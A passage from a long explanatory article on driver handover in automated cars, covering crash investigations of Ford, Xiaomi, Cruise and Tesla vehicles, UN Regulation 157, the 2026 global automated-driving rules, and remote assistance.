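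Speed also reduced the time available in Philadelphia. The crash happened in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, where the road's curve and crest limited a driver's view of the Hyundai to about 160 metres. At 72.4 mph, a driver would have 2.9 seconds before needing to brake hard, compared with 6.7 seconds at 45 mph. The car that swerved away may have shortened the time further, but NTSB could not determine when that car changed lanes because Ford's recorder kept only the last two seconds.

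BlueCruise had no special restrictions for roadworks that left the lanes open. The car had an optional feature that adjusted its speed to the limit, but drivers could set it to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB inferred from the car's speed that the feature was off. It thinks the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help if the car had been travelling at 45 mph.

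Alcohol complicates the evidence from both crashes. NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a test also found cannabis. Someone that drunk, driving that fast, might have crashed without any automation. The San Antonio crash is better evidence about BlueCruise because police found no signs that its driver was intoxicated. The driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped in a traffic lane.

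NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash and linked it to overreliance on the automation. The Volvo track experiments found a related problem, overtrust in drivers who were watching the road. Yet most of NTSB's recommendations concern the cars, because it considers instructions and warnings to drivers to have limited effect. It asked Ford to:

- detect short glances away that add up over time
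- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving
- choose speed settings that reflect what the system can handle

The changes NTSB requested from Ford apply only to new vehicles, so they would not improve monitoring in cars already on the road. NTSB also wants NHTSA to require better monitoring from every maker of Level 2 cars, and it repeated an earlier request for technology that detects drunk drivers. Congress had told the US Department of Transportation to require such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA had not yet proposed a rule when NTSB published its report.

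### Two to four seconds in Tongling

The Ford drivers received no useful warning of the vehicles ahead, but the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 did receive a warning before her crash near Tongling, in eastern China, on 29 March 2025. Roadworks had closed her side of the motorway and diverted traffic onto the other carriageway. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with Xiaomi's Level 2 motorway system on. Three people died when the car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire.

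Xiaomi published a timeline three days later. At 22:44:24 the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took control at 22:44:25, steering and pressing the brake pedal 31% of the way down. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, roughly two to four seconds after the warning. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

By these figures, the driver responded within about a second, faster than the average driver in most simulator experiments. A hard stop from 116 km/h takes 65 metres, which the car covers in two seconds at that speed. If the impact came two seconds after the warning, no human could have stopped in time. If it came after four seconds, full braking might just have been enough, but the driver pressed the pedal only about a third of the way. The timestamps are too coarse to determine which interval is correct, and they come from the car's manufacturer.

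The design depended on the car recognising a closed lane early enough for its driver to act. Emergency braking was no substitute for early recognition because, according to Xiaomi, it did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. About seven and a half minutes earlier, the car had warned the driver to hold the wheel. That reminder may have made her readier to act, but she could not have learned from it where the road was closed.

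In April 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to test software properly before sending it to customers' cars. That September Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update because their motorway assistance could fail to recognise or warn of some unusual situations. The ministry published draft mandatory safety requirements for Level 2 systems the same month.

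### A pull-over that made a collision worse

If a driver cannot take over in two seconds, one solution is for the car to reach safety by itself. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, relied on this in its driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her at about 19 mph.

The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, which must have taken at least 1.8 seconds. She survived with serious injuries.

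Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact. The software was also no longer tracking the woman, although her legs were still visible to one of the car's cameras.

The fallback here was a minimal risk manoeuvre, which relied on the assumption that the side of the road is safer than the middle. This is usually true after a minor scrape but false when someone is under the car, so the software had to detect whether someone was there before moving the car. A test that counted successful pull-overs would not have exposed the error, because the manoeuvre itself worked.

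Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. It estimated that without the change, a comparable crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate was below that range.

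California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging when it first met officials. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later admitted sending NHTSA a report that left out the dragging. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

### When the driver overrides the car

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn right at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas. It went straight into a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026).

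NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms part of this account. The driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The report does not state why the driver pressed the pedal or how long before the crash.

Tesla had already given a similar account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the car was travelling at 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash. Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

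The evidence so far does not support blaming the software for the car's speed, but NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it issued the report. Preliminary findings can change. After the Tempe crash, NTSB first reported that Uber's system recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and was not designed to alert the operator. Its later account changed the time to 1.2 seconds and included an alarm for the operator.

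Tesla designs its cars on the assumption that a driver who presses the accelerator means to go faster and has a good reason. That is usually right, and a car that ignored the pedal could prevent a driver from escaping danger. If investigators find that this driver pressed it by mistake, designers will have to consider whether a car should obey a driver who accelerates fully towards the end of a residential street. A takeover request would not have helped, because the driver had already taken control of the speed.

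### What crash reports leave out

A single crash can prove that an assumption is sometimes false, but not how often. Investigators do not examine trips on which a driver glanced at the screen in the same way and nothing happened. Without knowing how common those trips are, nobody can calculate how much the glances raise the risk. Investigators also learn little about crashes that the same systems may have prevented.

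Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was on, and that about two dozen people died in those crashes. These numbers are hard to interpret because a system may have been on without causing the crash, as the Katy crash shows.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Up to December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. These counts can't be used to rank the systems by safety because they aren't adjusted for how far each company's customers drive with the automation on. They also depend on how companies learn about crashes, so a company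 that collects less data can appear to have safer cars. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars sent, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a message the driver posted on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB called about it. NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably undercounts crashes involving Level 2 systems.

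Once investigators know about a crash, they still depend on what the car recorded. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module saved no data from the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and NTSB never found out why the data was missing. Without that data, investigators could not tell whether the sensors had detected the Honda. They also needed Ford's help to read much of the data from both cars. Without that help, neither they nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

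US rules require a car's crash recorder to store data such as speed and braking, but not whether automation was on or what alerts the driver received. The European Union requires recorders to store the status of safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB has asked for data on automation since 2017. NHTSA planned to consider adding it to the US requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

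## Approval rules and the record of eyes-off systems

After the San Antonio crash, investigators needed Ford's help to establish that the automation was on. UN Regulation 157 covers eyes-off driving, in which the driver may look away from the road, so someone may later have to work out whether the car or the person was driving. A car approved under the regulation must carry a recorder that shows how control passed between the system and the driver. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

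### The handover sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h. The amended version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

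The sequence begins with checks on whether the driver could take over, before anything goes wrong. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues a takeover request. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. If the car has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. These checks can show that the driver is present and awake, but a driver absorbed in a book would also pass them, since that driver still blinks and turns the pages.

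The takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the car's own screens must stop showing films. Within four seconds, the car must escalate the request and add vibration if there was none. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can't switch the system back on without restarting the car.

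If a driver falls asleep and the car uses all the time allowed for each check, it takes 30 seconds to detect this, warns the driver for 15, waits 10 for a response to the takeover request and needs about 7 to stop from 100 km/h. The car would travel 1.6 kilometres in that time. A camera that detects closed eyes can shorten the process, because the regulation allows the car to treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

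The ten-second rule sets the earliest moment at which the car may stop waiting for an unresponsive driver, but it does not guarantee that the driver will always have ten seconds. When the need for a handover is known in advance, as at a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to wait ten seconds and then stop before the exit. At 100 km/h, that requires at least 374 metres, with 278 for the ten seconds and 96 for braking at 4 m/s².

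When the car does not know in advance that the driver will need to take over, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, however little time remains. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, the rules treat the collision as imminent, and the car must make an emergency manoeuvre and may brake as hard as it can.

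### What the car must do about the lorry

In the blocked-lane example, the car reaches the lorry seven seconds after the takeover request, three seconds before it may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. To cover this case, a separate clause of the regulation requires the car to be able to stop short of a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates. The car can brake during the takeover request, and the table compares a car that holds its speed with one that brakes at 2 m/s² from the start.

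| Time after the request | Car holds 100 km/h | Car brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 194 m from the lorry | 194 m away |
| 4 s, latest escalation | 83 m away | 99 m away, at 71 km/h |
| 7 s | Hits the lorry | 49 m away, at 50 km/h |
| 10 s, earliest minimal risk manoeuvre | | 17 m away, at 28 km/h |
| 13.9 s | | Stopped, about 1.5 m short |

A car that waits for the driver before slowing has 4.2 seconds before it needs an emergency manoeuvre. Gentle braking gives the driver the full ten seconds. A system that relied on the driver to brake hard within 5.3 seconds, as in the original example, would fail this requirement. The car still needs the driver to get past the lorry, unless it can change lanes by itself.

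The regulation also ties the car's speed to what its sensors can detect and to the conditions. If low sun cuts the sensor range to 120 metres and packed snow limits braking to 2 m/s², the car can drive no faster than 79 km/h, even if it reacts instantly.

These protections all depend on the car recognising the lorry. After each start, the system has to detect at least one object at its declared range or beyond. This check would reveal a badly dirty sensor, but not whether the range will be the same twenty minutes later in fog. The lane-change rules also assume a maximum speed for approaching traffic. If the car detects nobody approaching in the next lane, it has to allow for a vehicle just beyond its sensors' range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The driver doing 180 km/h in the first example of this kind would exceed that speed.

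Several of the regulation's rules match what experiments suggest. If a driver takes the wheel during a request to take over, the system switches off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This would have helped the drivers in Gothenburg who ended the automation without looking ahead. Pressing the brake pedal overrides the car's braking only if the driver brakes harder than the car. The car may also suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, which is relevant to cases such as the Katy crash.

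### The global rules of June 2026

UN Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general, with almost identical technical content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the forum's sessions, shows that China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States were among those that voted for the technical regulation, and that Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

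Neither set of rules applied on the road immediately. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to UN Regulation 185. It takes effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other set, the technical regulation, has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

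The draft rules contain few numbers and set no measurable performance limits. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Each manufacturer must define its own operational design domain (ODD) and show in a safety case that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

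The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, which sets out responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development until the cars leave service. Evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. A late change to the rules requires manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits. After the cars go on sale, manufacturers must monitor them, report safety problems to the authorities and use what they learn to revise the list of hazards.

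This approach suits a technology that ranges from lane keeping to robotaxis, and it makes assumptions explicit. It is also harder for the authority's assessors, because they have to judge an argument, whereas under UN Regulation 157 they could time a warning.

### An assumption in a safety case

The following fragment is invented. It shows how a manufacturer might present one assumption about the sensors and one about the driver.

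| | Sensors | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On a dry motorway at up to 100 km/h, the car stops before any stationary vehicle, even if the driver does nothing | A driver who takes over does not cause a collision in the next lane |
| Assumption | The car recognises a stationary vehicle from 194 m in all but one encounter in 1,000 | All but one driver in 1,000 checks the next lane before steering |
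| Evidence | 3,000 recorded encounters, none recognised late | 30 drivers on a ring road, all of whom checked |
| Known gap | No recordings in dense fog, so the system is unavailable in fog | No urgent takeovers |
| Check in service | Fleet logs of recognition distance | Camera records of glances before each takeover |

By the 3/r rule, the 3,000 encounters support the sensor assumption with 95% confidence, as long as they represent the conditions in the ODD. The test of 30 drivers supports only the claim that fewer than about one in ten fail to check. The manufacturer would need to test a hundred times as many drivers, make a weaker claim, or use a design that does not depend on the check, such as one that resists steering into an occupied lane.

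An assessor can see this mismatch only if the manufacturer has to justify the number of drivers tested. Official guidance on the new rules has not yet settled this point. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission proposed in April to remove references to user numbers and statistical methods from the explanation of how much fallback testing is enough. In another proposal from the same day, the Commission encourages manufacturers to calculate how many participants they need and says they should not test only engineers. The second proposal is much better because small samples are the main weakness of the research on takeovers.

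### What the new rules ask of the fallback user

In the new rules, the "fallback user" is the person who must take over driving. Before handing over, the car has to judge whether that person is "suitably engaged", partly from where they are looking. Guidance accepted in the spring lists zones where they might look, including the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display, and allows that one zone may be enough in some situations. Drivers in the Gothenburg experiment looked at the instrument display when they should have been looking at the road, so a manufacturer that treated a glance at the display alone as enough would be accepting a known risk that the driver isn't watching the road.

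In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed a series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The car would have to strengthen its warnings if the user did not respond, pause the films and games it provides, and release the controls gradually. If there was too little time for a handover, it would have to bring itself to a safer state instead. UN Regulation 157 already has explicit rules on strengthening warnings and pausing films and games, so the handover in a Level 3 car approved under the newer regulation could, at least on paper, be less clearly specified than under Regulation 157. The group responsible for amendments holds its first meeting from 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

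### China, Britain and the United States

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026 and plans to enforce it from 1 July 2027. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries, but not automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver, and a Level 3 system must monitor whether its driver is able to take over. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety procedures and safety file, and then an independent laboratory runs tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Chinese officials told the UN forum that their rule builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

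The Chinese standard requires the driver to be "able" to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, the system must also check that the driver is available, and blinking counts as one of the signs. Nobody has a validated way to measure from a driver's eyes or heartbeat how well they would handle an emergency, so the effect of the Chinese requirement will depend on what inspectors accept as proof.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while an authorised system is driving. They cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, but remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, says that the time such a person has to intervene should suit the non-driving tasks they are allowed to do.

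After a takeover request, the driver's immunity continues until they take control or a set transition period runs out, whichever comes first. Suppose the period is ten seconds. If the car hits a lorry after seven seconds while the driver is still reaching for the wheel, the driver is not to blame for the driving. If the driver takes control after three seconds and swerves into a motorcyclist, they would generally have to answer for it. A driver who tries to help could therefore be in a worse legal position than one who does nothing. A court would have to decide what standard of driving to expect from someone who looked up from a book three seconds earlier.

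The Act's safety standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. The Scottish Law Commission, whose work helped lead to the Act, also considered requiring cars to be safer than the average driver. Some of the people it consulted thought all the options were too low. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Its safety standards must be specific and objective, which fits badly with a safety case, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the global rules into its own. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft global rules conflicted with existing US standards. NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, the design of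 displays and controls, and remote assistance. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace state rules with a federal framework.

US policy puts more effort into cars that have no driver. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, questioned whether driverless cars should still need manual controls, the same week the EU began to require cameras that watch the driver (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*).

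### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Two German carmakers, Mercedes and BMW, sold Level 3 cars to the public and then stopped. German regulators approved Mercedes' Drive Pilot in 2021, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, and sales began in 2022, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 followed in March 2024.

| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
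|---|---|---|
| Cars | S-Class and EQS | 7 Series |
| Top speed in Germany | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h from the end of 2024 | 60 km/h |
| Other markets | California and Nevada, up to 40 mph | None |
| Price in Germany | About €6,000 | €6,000 |

Both systems worked only on motorways. BMW's also worked in the dark, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. The BMW system used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as radar, cameras and a detailed map. If the driver did not respond to a takeover request, the car brought itself to a controlled stop.

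The low speeds made the handover much easier. At 60 km/h, a car that recognises a stationary lorry from 194 metres can wait ten seconds for its driver without slowing, then stop in the last 28 metres by braking at 5 m/s². At 95 km/h, it would reach the lorry in 7.4 seconds if it kept its speed, so it would have to slow down while it waited.

Neither company appears to have published how often its cars asked owners to take over, how long the owners took, or how often the cars had to stop by themselves. A few thousand owners could have provided the 3,000 independent takeovers that the simulator studies lacked, although researchers would still have learned little from them about handovers at 130 km/h.

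Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026, and BMW left its own system out of the 7 Series that spring. Heise reports that BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulation, which differs from state to state, and the system's value to customers.

Price and limited usefulness explain much of the lack of demand. BMW's Level 2 package in the iX3 costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. The €6,000 eyes-off system cost about four times as much and worked at less than half that speed. Its only advantage was that the driver could answer emails in a traffic jam. The hardware is expensive because the car must be able to keep steering and braking after a fault when nobody is watching the road. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes would need duplicate steering, braking and power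 systems to turn its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one.

The withdrawals are evidence mainly about what customers will pay for when eyes-off driving is confined to slow motorway traffic. Neither the makers' stated reasons nor any published crash record supports the conclusion that handovers do not work, but poor sales don't show that the handovers were safe.

Carmakers are still planning Level 3 systems. Mercedes is working on one for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving in 2028. In China, two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025, one for use at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. 纪雪洪, a researcher at North China University of Technology quoted by 蔺, expects Level 3 cars to reach large numbers in China between late 2026 and 2027. BYD is testing cars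 at up to 120 km/h, where handing control back to the driver is harder.

### The case for an eyes-off handover

Supporters of Level 3 can point to Volvo's test-track results, in which 28% of supervising drivers hit an obstacle but none did after a clear takeover request. Level 3 also makes responsibility clearer. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Most importantly, if the car can stop by itself, a driver's slow response only causes a delay.

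Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, as the two Ford crashes showed. The requirement for a car to reach the hard shoulder by itself at higher speeds is therefore important, but some roads have no hard shoulder, and the next lane may be too full for the car to cross.

The harder objection concerns obstacles that the car does not detect. Suppose a system fails to recognise one stationary vehicle in 10,000 (an invented figure). It crashes once in 10,000 encounters if nobody is watching, but about once in 36,000 if drivers are supervising and 28% of them fail to act. An eyes-off system therefore has to miss obstacles only 28% as often to be equally safe in this respect. The 28% comes from an unusual test and could be far from the true figure on the road, but any supervision that prevents some crashes raises the standard that an unsupervised car must meet. Meeting that standard takes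 the extra sensors that made the German systems expensive.

### The case for keeping the driver watching

The best argument for Level 2 is that a supervising driver can catch mistakes the car makes without detecting them. This lets manufacturers sell a useful system that needs cheaper hardware and works on far more roads. The UN has a separate regulation for these systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems and treats as Level 2 (United Nations). electrive reports that approval under this regulation lets BMW use its new system in 60 countries.

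The argument assumes that drivers watch, and that those who watch will act. Experiments, recordings of owners and crash investigations give reasons to doubt both assumptions. As systems improve, they can do more before the driver has to step in, and the rules increasingly allow this. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticises amendments endorsed in January that let a car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways. The FIA also warns against underestimating what supervision demands of people.

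The evidence is stronger for assistance that does less, since all the drivers on Volvo's track who had to steer throughout avoided the obstacle. A carmaker that wants to rely on the driver could leave them part of the driving, but it would give up hands-free driving, the feature customers find most attractive because it gives them less to do.

### The case for removing the driver as fallback

In late 2012 Google lent self-driving cars to employees for their motorway commutes. The employees had agreed to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. Soon some were using their phones or putting on make-up. One turned round at 65 mph to look for a charger on the back seat, and another fell asleep. After seeing this, Google dropped the idea of a car that shares the driving and began work on one that needs no driver, a project that became Waymo.

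The trial was informal, with no comparison group and no published count of lapses. The employees were meant to watch the road, so their behaviour is direct evidence against Level 2 but weaker evidence about drivers who are allowed to look away and are clearly asked to take over. Google's engineers applied their conclusion to both groups because someone who has stopped following the traffic has to understand it again before they can drive, whether or not they were allowed to look away. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes shows that cars without a human driver can work in the cities where it operates.

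The approach has not yet produced a car that an ordinary owner can take anywhere. A robotaxi company chooses and maps its streets, maintains the sensors and can keep the fleet off the road in a snowstorm, whereas the owner of a private car may want to drive it to the mountains. If a trip begins inside the ODD and ends outside it, someone still has to drive the last part. The car can stop in a lay-by for that handover, giving the driver as long as they like to take over.

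### Remote assistance

Driverless cars still meet situations they cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. They can then contact a person in a control centre. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs separates remote assistance, where that person gives information or advice while the car keeps driving, from remote driving, where the person controls the car. Delay affects the two very differently.

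If pictures take 0.15 seconds to arrive and commands take 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 100 km/h travels 7 metres during these delays, in addition to the distance it covers while the remote driver reacts. Like the reader, the remote driver joins the scene halfway through, but without the feel of the car, so nobody could rely on them to avoid the lorry. A remote assistant who only confirms that a stationary car may cross a junction can safely take ten seconds, provided that the car has stopped somewhere safe and remains responsible for avoiding collisions.

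Remote assistance staffing depends on how often cars need help and whether they need it at the same time. Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, a fleet of 1,000 cars would keep 30 assistants busy on average, so a company might employ 40 per shift to cover ordinary peaks. If an event then caused 400 cars to ask for help at once, and each request took two minutes, the last car would wait about 18 minutes.

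On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that the outage caused a surge in these requests, and that the delayed answers left cars standing in already congested streets.

A power cut can also disable the mobile network, and then having more remote assistants would not help. The car must be able to reach safety without them, which includes choosing where to stop and, as the Cruise crash showed, determining whether it is safe to move at all. UN experts left remote assistance out of the original version of the June rules and listed it for later work. The British paper suggests new requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support does not arrive.
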